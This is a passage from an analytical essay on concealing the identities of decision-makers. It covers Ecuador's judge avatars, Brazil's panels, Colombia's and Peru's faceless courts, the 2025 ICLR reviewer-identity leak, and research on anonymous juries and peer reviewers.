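If judges can choose whether to use an avatar, a defendant who sees one may conclude that the judge thinks he is dangerous. Anonymous juries raise a similar problem, and King's proposal to give every American juror a number suggests a solution. Courts could use avatars in every online hearing of a certain type, so that an avatar would reveal nothing about the judge's opinion of the defendant.

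Using avatars for witnesses needs a separate justification, given Colombia's experience with secret testimony. It is much less worrying if the defence knows who the witness is and can question them freely.

Some Ecuadorians would go further. *Jueces sin rostro en Ecuador* (Acuña-Galindo, Ruiz-Coronel and García-Segarra, 2025) concluded that the country could introduce faceless judges without substantial constitutional reform, and that Colombia's experience was solid evidence that they could work. The Colombian evidence is too thin to justify that confidence, and Colombia's Constitutional Court turned against secret identities in 2000.

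Full concealment would depend heavily on whoever kept the judges' names, which in Ecuador would presumably be the Judicial Council. In December 2023 the authorities arrested the Council's then president, Wilman Terán, in an investigation into a drug trafficker's influence over judges, prosecutors and police. Judges might therefore worry about the Council holding a secret list of their names, and defendants might want someone outside it to check for conflicts of interest, although the arrest proves nothing about the present Council.

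### Guards or avatars?

Jimenez Mora (2026), in *Avatares digitales para jueces*, reported that Ecuadorian jurists criticised the avatars and thought physical security and institutional support should come first. The Council's own figures support them. Registro Oficial's *Sexto Suplemento Nº 353* (2026), an issue of the official gazette, contains a security plan that the Council approved on 6 August. According to a survey from May, 127 court employees had reported threats and 23 had been victims of violence, but only 58 had personal protection, so at least 69 of the threatened employees had none. Of the 300 court offices in the survey, 116 had no security.

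Between January 2024 and May 2026, the gazette also lists 11 attacks on individuals, three on buildings and 142 false bomb alarms (about five a month). Avatars don't protect against bomb threats, which affect everyone in the courthouse.

They also do little to protect a judge who is travelling. On 17 September, gunmen followed Ramón Darío Abad Gallardo, a judge in the town of El Triunfo, and shot him dead as he travelled through La Troncal, in a neighbouring province. Loaiza (2026), in *Ecuador reforzará la seguridad de los jueces que asumirán casos de corrupción*, reported it as one of several murders that year of people connected with the courts. An avatar might have helped if the killers had first identified him at a hearing. But a judge in a small town is easy to identify, and a gang can wait outside the courthouse to follow one.

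The best argument for avatars is that guards are scarce and the courts do not control them. The Council acknowledged that it had no power to provide security. Judges have to apply to the interior ministry, whose rules require a real and imminent danger that is very likely to materialise. Under a July agreement, the courts would get up to 200 police officers over three years, subject to risk reports and the availability of officers. Even all 200 would cover the 116 unprotected offices with only one officer each, leaving 84 for the National Court, which is equivalent to a supreme court, the large court complexes and everywhere else.

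This dependence is more uncomfortable in corruption cases. A judge trying a former minister may have to ask the minister's old colleagues for a bodyguard, but he can use an avatar without their help. Echeverria Vásquez (2026) reported in *Corte Nacional defiende uso de avatares digitales para proteger a jueces* that the president of the National Court supported avatars for judges in corruption and organised-crime cases.

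Ecuador can use both avatars and guards. In September the Council met police and military commanders about protecting the judges who would hear these cases, and officials were assessing the risks to more than 50 of them. The online hearing may protect a judge more than the avatar does, since he doesn't have to travel to court. The May survey recommended studying online hearings to reduce travel by dangerous defendants and court officials. The avatar is a cheap addition that does the accused little harm if he still gets the judge's name, but it doesn't replace a guard.

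### Three names on one decision

Brazil's main approach is to name the judges but hide any disagreement among them. In August 2011 police officers murdered Patrícia Acioli, a judge in the state of Rio de Janeiro who had tried officers for killings. They shot her 21 times outside her home. Her death added urgency to an existing bill on judges' safety, which became Law 12,694 in July 2012.

Under the law, a judge in a case about a criminal organisation can ask for a panel to make a particular decision, such as ordering an arrest, giving a verdict or moving a prisoner to a maximum-security prison. He must explain in writing why the case endangers him and notify the body that oversees judges' conduct. An electronic draw then picks two more criminal judges to join him. The panel can meet in secret if publicity would make its decision less effective. All three judges must sign the decision, which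 gives reasons but does not mention any dissent.

This avoids several faults of the older systems. The accused knows who decided, so he can look into the judges' competence and connections. The draw makes it harder for a government to choose judges who will convict. The judge also has to justify each panel, which should help prevent the kind of overuse seen in Colombia.

The law also lets judges who handle criminal cases temporarily use special number plates that do not reveal who is using the car. This concealment is unusually precise because it hides information that a gang following a judge would want but that is useless to a defence lawyer preparing a recusal request.

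The accused's right to seek recusal is still not fully protected. The law sets no deadline for telling him the names of the two extra judges, and if he first sees them on the signed decision, he can object only afterwards. The court could easily fix this by announcing the names before the panel meets, but that would also give an attacker time to reach the judges.

### Why hide a vote?

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack explain the logic of hiding votes in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), an article about international courts. They argue that such a court cannot fully achieve judicial independence, accountability and transparency at once. They use "accountability" mainly to mean that governments can decide whether to reappoint a judge, and "transparency" to mean that outsiders can see each judge's position through published votes or separate opinions.

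A judge who wants another term has a reason to vote as governments would like if they control her reappointment and can see her votes. This makes her less independent. A court can remove that pressure by ending reappointment, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it introduced single nine-year terms in 2010. Its judges can publish dissents without risking their jobs. The Court of Justice of the European Union kept renewable terms but issues one judgment with no dissents, so governments can't tell which judges to reward or punish.

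Dunoff and Pollack were writing about governments, but the comparison with gangs is useful. A gang that can kill a judge has even more power over her than a government that can refuse her a second term, and changing the length of her term will not reduce that power. Hiding her vote might, because the gang would not know whether she had defied it.

How much this helps depends on whether the gang minds attacking the wrong judge. Suppose it threatens a panel of three, and two of the judges are each as likely to convict as to acquit. If the votes are public and the gang attacks those who voted to convict whenever the panel convicts, the third judge faces no risk if she votes to acquit and a 75 percent risk if she votes to convict, the chance that at least one colleague joins her.

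Now suppose the votes are secret and the gang attacks the whole panel after any conviction. Her risk is still 75 percent if she votes to convict, but it is 25 percent if she votes to acquit, because the other two may convict without her. Giving in now reduces her risk by 50 percentage points instead of 75, so she has less reason to do it. But she is no safer if she votes honestly, and she is in more danger if she gives in. Secrecy could also make her safer if the gang is reluctant to kill judges who may have voted its way.

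Hiding votes works more reliably against bribery. A judge who has taken money to acquit can vote to convict and blame the other two judges. The gang can pay only for an acquittal, not for an individual vote, and an acquittal normally takes two votes.

Even governments sometimes punish one judge for a decision made by a whole panel. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body kept its members' individual opinions anonymous, but its reports named the three members who had heard each appeal. Those names were enough for the United States to block Seung Wha Chang's reappointment in 2016 because it disliked several reports from panels on which he had sat.

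Vote secrecy also prevents the defence from learning whether a conviction was unanimous or by two votes to one, and from seeing a dissenting judge's reasons, which might have helped on appeal. The public can't follow each judge's record either. These drawbacks are much smaller than those in Peru.

### From hidden votes to hidden judges

Some Brazilian states have used panels more broadly. Alagoas set up a permanent five-judge court for organised crime in 2007. In 2012, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court accepted the Alagoas court's collective decisions but struck down other parts of the state law. A 2019 amendment to Law 12,694 allowed permanent panels elsewhere.

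A five-judge court opened in 2025 in the southern Brazilian state of Santa Catarina to hear cases about criminal organisations. Its judges reportedly appear in online hearings with altered faces and voices. Its decisions carry a collective signature, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 law's requirement that every member of a panel sign the decision. The court's defenders could argue that this requirement covers only the temporary panels, or that a signed original in the court's records is enough. Colombia's government also relied on signed originals.

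If the five judges' names are public, an attacker can threaten all of them. A defendant can look for conflicts of interest, but if he finds one, he may not know whether that judge had any part in his case. He would have to ask the court to exclude the judge and then take its word that it had done so.

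## Do the names stay secret, and does secrecy keep decision-makers safe?

All of these arrangements depend on attackers not finding out who the judge is. In Colombia, gunmen attacked at least two secret judges within two years of the 1990 decree.

One was a woman known only as Judge No. 103. The Christian Science Monitor reported that she fled into exile in August 1991 after trying to investigate a massacre of farmers in the Urabá region, and that killers then murdered her father and the judge who took over the case. This account almost certainly confuses her with an earlier judge in the same case, whose identity was public and who left the country under government protection. *Justice for Justice* (Bonilla Pardo, 1992), the study behind Pahl's figures, dates the murder of the earlier judge's father to May 1989 and that of the replacement judge to July 1989, more than a year before Colombia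 began hiding its judges. The two deaths are therefore evidence of the danger to named judges, not of a leak.

Judge 103 came later, and on 17 June 1991 she convicted a former mayor and several other men of taking part in the massacres. Less than two months afterwards, gunmen fired machine guns at her armoured car in the north of Bogotá. Somebody had evidently worked out who she was, or at least which car she used. It is unclear how, but army officers were among the accused in the Urabá case, and they could probably learn a judge's name more easily than a drug trafficker could. Secrecy may have helped keep her safe until the verdict, but it did not prevent a revenge attack.

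The other judge, Myriam Rocío Vélez, was trying Pablo Escobar for the 1986 murder of Guillermo Cano, a newspaper publisher. On 18 September 1992, before she could give a verdict, four gunmen killed her and three bodyguards a few blocks from her home in Medellín. The Christian Science Monitor's *Colombians Worry About Narco-Terrorism's Return* and The Independent's *Judge murdered* (1992) both describe her as one of the secret judges. Judicial officials said she had been about to convict Escobar. Medellín's police chief called Escobar's responsibility for her murder indisputable, but he said so within days of the killing and before any trial.

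Vélez was the third judge in the Cano case to die, according to The Independent. Another was presumably Carlos Valencia García, whose name was not kept secret. Gunmen shot him in August 1989, minutes after he confirmed an arrest warrant for Escobar in the same case.

Two attacks do not prove Carlos Rodríguez Mejía's claim that everyone knew who the judges were. But they give only a minimum count of the leaks, because someone who learns a judge's name and offers a bribe may leave no trace.

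### How a name gets out

Peru's judges told the UN's special rapporteur that their identities were easy to discover, especially in the provinces and small towns, and they did not feel that the system protected them (United Nations, 1998). This was his general impression from interviews, so it is hard to tell how often names leaked, but the judges were in a good position to know.

Judges are hard to keep anonymous in small courts. A provincial court may have only a few senior judges, and local lawyers know them all. If one is on holiday and another is sitting in the courtroom next door, the lawyers can rule both out.

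Colombia had a similar problem on a larger scale. Cumaraswamy lists six regions with secret courts, and the International Commission of Jurists' *Attacks on Justice 2000* (2000) counts 58 trial judges in the system that closed in 1999, an average of fewer than ten per region. In the earlier illustrative example, approaching a judge at random broke even with ten candidates, so an attacker who knew only the region might have found a guess worthwhile.

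Court staff who assign the case, bring the judge the file or drive the judge's car could also sell the judge's name or give it up under threat. In May 1989 the ELN, a guerrilla army, kidnapped two judges of the superior court in Pamplona to check the files of a case, and released them five days later. Such a group might well kidnap court officials to get a list of judges' names.

Voice distorters disguise the sound of a judge's voice but not the judge's vocabulary or favourite questions, which a lawyer who appears in the same courts every week may recognise. Written rulings contain similar clues.

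An attacker can also combine clues from several cases if the judge keeps the same code. Suppose each case lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, perhaps because they were away or busy. Six cases would narrow 58 candidates to about one.

Bodyguards can also give a judge away, because neighbours who see an armed escort outside an ordinary house every morning can guess that somebody important lives there. Judge 103 had an armoured car and Vélez had three guards, and attackers found both of them on the road. Secrecy and physical protection can conflict, though it would be foolish to remove the guards for this reason.

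Even a careful system will probably leak names occasionally. Peru's anonymous courts heard about 3,000 terrorism trials in five years, according to a Supreme Court estimate that IFEX reported. If one trial in 1,000 had exposed a judge, there would have been about three exposures. A system can therefore have a few known leaks and still protect most of its judges.

### The dispute over Colombia's killings

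Rodríguez Mejía also denied that secrecy was the reason fewer judges were killed. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the murders peaked during Escobar's attacks in 1989 and 1990 and fell sharply after Escobar's death in 1993. On this view, judges became safer because Escobar, their most dangerous enemy, was dead.

Bonilla Pardo's yearly figures are the most useful, but they end in 1991. They cover judges and other legally trained officials, and include only cases where the violence clearly resulted from the victim's work. The figures for single years before 1991 can be calculated from his totals and the changes he reports.

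| Period | Cases of violence, including threats | Killings and attempted killings |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1982 | 17 | 11 |
| 1983–1984 | 20 | 7 |
| 1985–1988 | 69 | 42, including 31 deaths at the Palace of Justice |
| 1989 | 24 | 12 |
| 1990 | 15 | 8 |
| 1991 | 22 | 9 |

Killings and attempts fell by a third in 1990, when judges' names were still public for nearly the whole year. They rose slightly in 1991, the first year of secret judges. Most of the victims in 1991 were not secret judges, so the rise doesn't show that secrecy failed. Guerrillas had become the main source of violence, and they mainly attacked judges in rural areas such as Arauca, near the Venezuelan border. Traffickers attacked judges much less often than before, which Bonilla Pardo attributes to the surrender of several leaders of the Medellín cartel.

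The public order judges are more informative, because the 1990 decree was supposed to protect their identities. Three of them, two from Medellín and one from Bucaramanga, were murdered within ten weeks in 1989. Bonilla Pardo describes threats against these judges in 1990 but no murders. In 1991 gunmen attacked Judge 103, and in 1992 they killed Vélez. The lull in murders therefore seems to have begun before secrecy did, although the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the pattern.

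Escobar's movements also support the critics. He surrendered in 1991, escaped in July 1992 and was at large when Vélez died two months later. The secrecy rules were the same while he was in prison as after he escaped, so his freedom to organise attacks probably mattered more to her safety than the mirror did.

Secrecy may still have saved lives. Without it, traffickers might have killed five judges in 1992 instead of one. The yearly totals cannot show whether it did, because secrecy began at about the same time as the cartel leaders' surrender, and both could have reduced attacks on the same judges. Physical protection also changed. After several murders in 1989, the superior court in Medellín got a mobile police station, a metal detector, armoured cars and bodyguards, but the authorities removed the police station and the detector six months later and the bodyguards some months after that.

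Extending the series to 1999 would not remove this problem, and the available figures do not form a series. According to Cumaraswamy, half of the 26 jurists killed for their work worldwide in 1996 were Colombian. He also cites studies indicating that attacks on Colombian judges had increased in recent years, which could be consistent with a sharp fall after Escobar's death if the violence then rose again. For 1999, the International Commission of Jurists reports that at least 31 judges, lawyers and prosecutors were threatened or attacked, and that at least 40 officials of the prosecutors' investigation unit were killed.

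These numbers count different groups of people. The Christian Science Monitor's figure of 48 deaths in 1989, for example, includes lawyers and is four times Bonilla Pardo's count of killings and attempts for the same year. Part of the large apparent fall from those 48 deaths to the 13 jurists killed in 1996 might therefore come from the change of definition.

Comparing secret judges with ordinary ones does not help much either. In 1991 gunmen attacked one of Colombia's roughly 82 secret judges, or about 1.2 percent. The other eight killings and attempts in the table amount to about 0.2 percent of the country's remaining judges. The rate for secret judges was six or seven times higher, but they heard the most dangerous cases, so the difference does not show that secrecy made them less safe. A fair comparison would need named judges who heard similar cases at the same time.

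Peru may offer something closer to that. IFEX reported that judges at two lower levels of court for terrorism cases had never been anonymous, and the UN's rapporteur heard of no terrorist attacks on judges between 1992 and 1997. If both are right, named judges handled terrorism cases in those years without being attacked, so something other than anonymity must have kept them safe. But Peru's decree required secrecy for all judges in terrorism trials, which is hard to reconcile with IFEX's account. The lower courts also mostly handled the early stages of a case, when the law gave judges little choice about detaining the suspect, so insurgents had less to gain by threatening them.

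### The Cali sentences

A count of murders also misses the threats and bribes that worked. A cartel has no reason to kill a judge who has done what it wanted, so a year with few murders could mean that the judges were safe or that they had given in.

This worry arose when a secret judge in Cali sentenced Miguel and Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, the leaders of the Cali cartel, to only 10 and 12 years in prison, although the judge could have given them longer sentences. The Christian Science Monitor reported widespread speculation that the cartel had bought or threatened the judge, but it offered no evidence of either. Lenient sentences can also result from gaps in the evidence or a reduction for cooperating.

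Anonymity made the accusation harder to test. If the judge's name had been public, reporters could have compared these sentences with the judge's earlier ones or looked for signs of sudden wealth. An honest judge could not easily answer the accusation either, because defending the sentences in public would have meant giving up anonymity.

### The leak at a machine-learning conference

The best-documented loss of anonymity happened in academic publishing. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, researchers anonymously review papers submitted by others, and an anonymous area chair weighs the reviews and the authors' replies. Acceptance can help a researcher's career, so authors have a reason to influence their reviewers.

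On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference learned that a fault in OpenReview, the website that ran their reviewing, let users obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the fault in about an hour, but an hour later the organisers heard that a dataset of submission details was already circulating. The leak covered over 10,000 papers, or 45 percent of the conference (ICLR, 2025). Early the next morning, the organisers discovered that someone had named reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

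People quickly used the information. The organisers received reports that authors and reviewers had tried to collude. They also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In a later retrospective, ICLR wrote that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores.

Somebody had probably used the fault before the public leak. It had appeared about three weeks earlier, when authors began replying to their reviews, and the organisers heard that somebody might have exploited it as early as 11 November. An author who looked up a reviewer then would have had more than two weeks to approach them before anyone knew of the problem.

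The organisers froze the discussion, returned every review and score to its state before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair. Restoring the scores removed any changes that reviewers had made under pressure. Reassigning the chairs protected the next stage, because the leaked list no longer showed who would weigh the reviews. The organisers had also considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much work. They banned the person who had spread the names, and rejected the papers of authors and reviewers who had tried to collude.

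Some reviewers had presumably raised their scores because the authors had answered their objections well, and the reset erased those changes too. The new chairs had to judge from the discussion what would have happened if it had continued normally. They got more time and could consult two colleagues on difficult papers. The repair also did little to protect the exposed reviewers, since a disappointed author could still take revenge years later.

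A court could copy part of this by replacing an exposed judge and repeating the affected hearings. But a defendant who expected to lose, or wanted a delay, would then have a reason to expose the judge, and could do the same to the replacement. ICLR's organisers also had an untouched set of reviews to return to, whereas a court would have to bring back witnesses, who may be as frightened as the judge.

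The leak is strong evidence that hidden decision-makers can attract threats and bribes soon after losing their anonymity, even when nobody's freedom is at stake. It also shows that one fault in a central computer system can expose many people at once. The fault at OpenReview exposed the people handling thousands of papers, while the attackers in Colombia seem to have found their judges one at a time.

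It is much weaker evidence about how often exposure leads to an approach. ICLR has not said how many of the conference's 18,054 reviewers received threats or bribe offers, so the danger could be small or serious. There is also no comparison group of similar reviewers whose names were public from the start. Those reviewers might get fewer approaches, because people would not be reacting to a sudden leak, or more, because authors would have months to plan.

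ICLR says that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in previous years, and takes this as a sign that the repair worked. This is some reassurance about the conference as a whole, but not about individual papers. If bribes or threats had produced 50 of ICLR's 5,355 acceptances, less than 1 percent, the overall relation would hardly have changed.

### What data would settle the question

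For Colombia, researchers would need a monthly record of every judge who heard terrorism and drug cases from about 1988 to 2002. It would have to show whether the judge was anonymous, who the defendants were, what physical protection the judge had, and every known threat, bribe offer and attack. Researchers could then compare judges who heard similar cases in the same city before and after secrecy began.

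July 1999 would be especially useful for testing whether secrecy protects judges, because Colombia stopped hiding its trial judges then while the armed conflict continued. If secrecy had been protecting them, attacks on the new specialised judges should have risen compared with attacks on other criminal judges in the same places. Escobar had been dead for more than five years, so his death could not explain a change. Researchers would have to account for the somewhat different set of cases that the new courts heard.

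Murders alone would probably be too rare to show whether secrecy protects judges. Studying 58 secret trial judges over eight and a half years would give researchers about 490 judge-years of data. If two in 100 judges would be attacked each year without secrecy, researchers would expect about ten attacks, or about five if secrecy halved the danger. But even if secrecy did nothing, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing five or fewer. Threats are more common, so they would be a better test, as long as secret and named judges reported them equally often.

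The way a threat arrived would also help show whether a secret judge's name had leaked. A call to the judge's home shows that it had, and retired judges could report such calls confidentially. A letter to the court addressed to "the judge" shows only that somebody disliked the case. Former traffickers and guerrillas could say whether they had looked for a judge and given up, which would be the clearest evidence that secrecy worked and the least likely to appear in court records.

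ICLR could answer its part of the question more easily by surveying the reviewers of the leaked papers and of the other 55 percent, then publishing how many in each group received a threat or an offer, and when. It could also compare how reviewers in the two groups changed their scores before the reset. If the leaked papers were otherwise similar to the rest, the difference between the groups would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of exposure. ICLR would need to analyze the 600 papers with reviewers' names in the comments separately, because anyone reading those pages could see the names without finding the dataset.

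## Does anonymity change the decision?

Anonymous judges and jurors know that their names are secret, and this could affect their verdicts. Supporters expect anonymity to help, because people who aren't afraid can concentrate on the evidence. David Graeven, a jury consultant, has said that anxious jurors follow arguments less well and rely more on their biases. Critics reply that jurors may take less care if nobody can hold them responsible for the result. Jurors may also infer from their own anonymity that the defendant is dangerous.

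Counting convictions is a hard way to test these ideas, because all three could produce more of them. If a gang has been frightening jurors into acquitting its members, hiding the jurors should lead to more convictions, most of them presumably correct. Careless or suspicious jurors might also convict more often, but less accurately. Looking at which verdicts change would help tell the ideas apart. Suspicion should matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced and a hint of danger could tip the decision. Carelessness should make verdicts depend less on the evidence, which would produce wrong acquittals as well as wrong convictions.

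Fear can also push jurors towards a conviction. Carter (2024), in *Should Donald Trump's jury really remain anonymous?*, recalls that jurors received threats in 1992 after acquitting the police officers who beat Rodney King, and that several reportedly moved out of Los Angeles. In 2011 a Florida jury acquitted Casey Anthony of murdering her daughter. When the court released the jurors' names three months later, some asked for police protection, and at least one quit her job and left town. Anonymity might protect an unpopular defendant from a frightened jury, but Carter notes that jurors who know the court will eventually release their names may still feel the pressure.

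### The 1998 experiment

Most claims about how anonymity affects verdicts go back to one mock-jury experiment that Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham published in 1998. They compared anonymous juries with identifiable ones and varied the strength of the evidence. They told some anonymous jurors that the secrecy would protect them from outside harassment, and others that it was for their safety.

Mangat writes that the anonymous jurors returned "approximately 15% more guilty verdicts", which could mean an increase of 15 percentage points or a relative increase of 15 percent. Lawyers who quote the figure rarely say which they mean. If half of the identifiable juries convicted, an increase of 15 percentage points would raise the conviction rate to 65 percent, or about one extra conviction in every seven trials. A relative increase of 15 percent would raise it only to 57.5 percent, or about one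 extra conviction in every 13 trials.

The strength of the evidence had a very large effect on the verdicts, and the gap between anonymous and identifiable juries was widest when the evidence was overwhelming. For that gap to be large, some identifiable juries must have acquitted a defendant who looked plainly guilty. So anonymity may have made jurors less merciful rather than less accurate. That would still be a loss for defendants, but a much less alarming one than convictions on weak evidence. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that anonymous jurors stop paying attention. But differences between conditions within one experiment are often due to chance, so this reading is tentative.

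The results on punishment are harder to interpret. Anonymity was not related to how severe the punishments were overall, but anonymous juries chose the harshest punishment more often. They may have been more lenient in other cases, or the overall difference may have been too small to detect.

The explanation jurors were given for their anonymity made no significant difference to their verdicts. Mangat finds this worrying, because courts rely on explanations to prevent prejudice. But it is also mild evidence against the theory that anonymity leads jurors to convict by signalling that the defendant is dangerous. If that were so, jurors who were told that their safety was at stake should have convicted more often than those who were told about harassment. The test was fairly weak, though, because both explanations implied that jurors needed protection from somebody. A better comparison would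 be with jurors who believed that every jury in the courthouse was anonymous.

The experiment measured some possible harms of anonymity but could not test the main argument for it, because the mock jurors faced no threats. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison, so they may take less care than real jurors whether or not they are anonymous. As Carter notes, the jurors in the study were unknown even to the lawyers, so the result may not apply when the court hides names only from the public.

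Mangat in 2018 and Carter in 2024 both still relied on this experiment, which suggests that nobody published a well-known replication in the 26 years between it and Carter's paper.

### Does a number make people careless?

Mangat warns that anonymity causes deindividuation, a loss of self-awareness in groups. He argues that anonymous jurors may put in less effort or go along with the majority without thinking for themselves.

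Some of the support for this comes from experiments Philip Zimbardo published in 1969, in which women could give other people electric shocks. In groups, anonymous women gave longer shocks than identifiable ones, but among women acting alone, anonymity had the opposite effect. If this carries over to courts, anonymity could be worse for juries and panels of judges than for a single faceless judge like those who held trials in Colombia. But Zimbardo tested groups and individuals in separate experiments, so the contrast between them is weak evidence, and giving a shock has little in common with weighing testimony.

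Another problem with applying the theory to juries is that people slack off in groups mainly when the other members can't tell who is doing the work. An anonymous juror is hidden from the defendant or the newspapers, but the other 11 jurors will still notice if he has nothing to say about the evidence. Outsiders can't check how hard jurors work even when the jurors are named.

### When it helps to be answerable

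The argument about carelessness assumes that people decide better when they have to answer for their decisions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who reviewed the research on accountability with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. They also need to be free of pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

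People who know their audience's views can take a short cut and adopt whatever position the audience will accept. Without that knowledge, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes them examine their own reasoning. The same short cut exists outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that would please the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

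Even the right kind of accountability has limits, because paying closer attention does not help much if people don't realise that something is misleading them. In one experiment, participants watched a videotaped confession and judged whether the suspect had given it voluntarily. Some expected to justify their answer to a local criminal court judge, while others were told that their answers would stay confidential. The first group watched more carefully, but the camera angle, which should have been irrelevant, still biased their judgments.

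These findings suggest that naming jurors does little good in the cases where courts are most likely to withhold their names. After a notorious crime, jurors usually know what their neighbours want. If the neighbours will learn who they are, the easiest course is to return the popular verdict. In an obscure case, jurors are less likely to know what anyone wants, so being identifiable might make them more careful. But they don't have to explain their verdict, so even then the effect is probably small. Requiring an anonymous jury to give reasons, as Mangat proposes, might improve its decisions more than publishing its members' names would.

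Unlike anonymous juries, hidden judges give reasons, which an appeal court reads. This can be a good form of accountability if the judge cannot predict what the appeal court wants. In Colombia, however, the appeal tribunal automatically reviewed every acquittal, so a judge who convicted was less likely to have to defend the decision. In Peru, judges could easily guess how the officials who knew their names viewed terrorism defendants. Secrecy there hid the judges from the defence and the public but not from the government. By Tetlock's criteria, this was about the worst arrangement, because the judges were still accountable to someone and knew which decision that person preferred.

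### Reviewers who sign, and reviewers who don't

Academic journals, unlike courts, have run randomised trials of anonymity. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one, chosen at random, to be identified to the authors. The quality of the reviews was practically the same, averaging 3.09 on a five-point scale for identified reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones. The two groups also made similar recommendations about publication. But 35 percent of the reviewers asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23 percent of the others.

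Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues (2000) got a different result in a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Signed reviews were better and more courteous, took longer to write, and were more likely to recommend publication. However, the trial included only reviewers who had already agreed to sign, about three-quarters of those the journal asked. It therefore left out the people most afraid of being named, who might have written blander reviews if forced to sign.

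Anonymity did not improve the reviews in either trial, so for reviewers who are not especially frightened, the case for it rests mostly on recruitment. If judges reacted the same way, naming them would have little effect on the quality of their rulings but would make it harder to find people willing to serve. Like the mock jurors, the psychiatry reviewers were kinder when the person they were judging could find out who they were. This could be good or bad, depending on whether the anonymous decisions were too harsh or the identified ones too soft.

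*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences. It covers partial concealment, where the public can read a review but does not learn who wrote it. About 35 percent of reviewers feared being identified from a published review, and about 45 percent did not. Senior researchers were no less worried than junior ones. The survey closed in September 2025, more than two months before the ICLR leak, so the fear was not a reaction to it.

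About 80 percent of reviewers said they were equally critical at open and closed conferences, 12 percent said they were more critical when their reviews might become public, and 6 percent said they were less critical. Among those who felt the most fear, however, more said they softened their criticism (about 26 percent) than sharpened it (17 percent). Some reviewers who had changed their approach said they wanted to avoid public fights, and some mentioned retaliation. These are self-reports, and reviewers may not notice, or admit, that they have softened their criticism.

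About half of the reviewers said that the prospect of publication gave them more reason to write a good review. To look for this effect, Rao and colleagues used AI to grade 4,244 reviews from ICLR, which publishes every review, and NeurIPS, another large conference, which publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. ICLR's reviews were about 6.5 percent more correct and 2.2 percent more complete, but reviewers' support for their criticisms did not differ significantly. The conferences had different reviewers and papers, and the reviews came from different years, so openness may not be the cause. At best, publishing reasons without names modestly improves most reviewers' work, but it makes the most fearful reviewers more timid. A court that published its anonymous judges' rulings might expect similar effects, but with more fear, because judges risk being murdered while reviewers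 risk a grudge.

### Why conviction rates settle so little

The reported gap in conviction rates between Colombia's secret and ordinary courts is much larger than the gap in the mock-jury result, but it may not be due to anonymity alone. The secret courts' other rules could have raised their conviction rate even if the judges had been named.

The choice of cases creates another problem, which would remain even if the rules were identical. Suppose juries convict in 90 percent of strong cases and 30 percent of weak ones, whether or not they are anonymous. If 80 percent of the cases before anonymous juries are strong, those juries will convict 78 percent of the time. If 40 percent of the cases before named juries are strong, they will convict 54 percent of the time. The 24-point gap would be due entirely to the mix of cases, and it is bigger than the gap in the experiment.

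In the United States, the direction of this bias is unclear. American judges choose anonymous juries partly for defendants with links to organised crime or a history of tampering with witnesses. Prosecutors may have spent years building such cases, which would make the evidence unusually strong, but it may be unusually weak if the defendant has successfully frightened witnesses. Individual trials, such as Edwin Edwards's two in 2000, can't show the direction either, because nobody knows what named juries would have done with the same charges.

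Researchers could partly correct for the strength of the evidence by asking trial judges how they would have decided. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* compared juries' verdicts with the verdicts the judges would have given in more than 300 trials, and recorded how strong both thought the evidence was. When the evidence was of middling strength, judges tended to favor conviction more often than juries did. If anonymous juries convicted much more often than named juries in cases where the judge would have acquitted, that would be a worrying sign that anonymity makes juries more likely to convict.

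Comparing the jury's verdict with the judge's view of the case is less reliable when the jury is anonymous, because a judge who has ordered an anonymous jury has usually already heard that the defendant is dangerous. That could affect how the judge sees the evidence. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* also found that the pattern of agreement depended partly on whether judges or jurors rated the evidence. It would be safer to have independent lawyers rate the evidence from transcripts that don't reveal whether the jury was anonymous.

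### An experiment with real juries

The best study would assign anonymity at random, as courts have done with other jury procedures. *Speaking Rights* describes how four Arizona counties randomly assigned all their civil jury trials between June 1997 and January 1998 to one of two procedures, to test whether jurors should be allowed to discuss the evidence before the end of the trial. A state could do the same with anonymity in ordinary criminal cases. One group of juries would have public names, another would have names known only to the parties, and a third would have names hidden from the parties as well. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of hiding jurors' names from the public, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of also hiding them from the defendant.

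Such a trial would need about 170 juries in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point increase in the conviction rate, from 50 percent with named juries to 65 percent with anonymous ones. Detecting a relative increase of 15 percent, from 50 to 57.5 percent, would take about 690 in each group. Carter cites an estimate of about a dozen trials a year with secret jurors, and at that rate it would take 14 years to collect even 170. In *Juror Privacy via Anonymity*, Ressler (2024) argues that anonymity should become the default in most civil and criminal trials. A state that agreed with her could introduce the change in a few randomly chosen courts at a time and learn whether it was a mistake before extending it to the rest.

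Besides counting verdicts, researchers should ask jurors after each trial how frightened they had been, how dangerous they thought the defendant was, and what they remembered of the evidence. If anonymous jurors convicted more often and rated defendants as more dangerous, suspicion would be the likely reason. If they remembered less of the evidence, carelessness would be more likely.

A judge could not ethically reveal jurors' names at random in a trial of violent gangsters, so researchers would learn little about fear in the cases where it matters most from an experiment that assigned anonymity at random. They could get closer to those cases by including only trials in which the judge was unsure whether anonymity was necessary. They could also show a recording of one trial to many mock juries and, as far as an ethics board allowed, give half of them a reason to worry that somebody might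 contact them afterwards.

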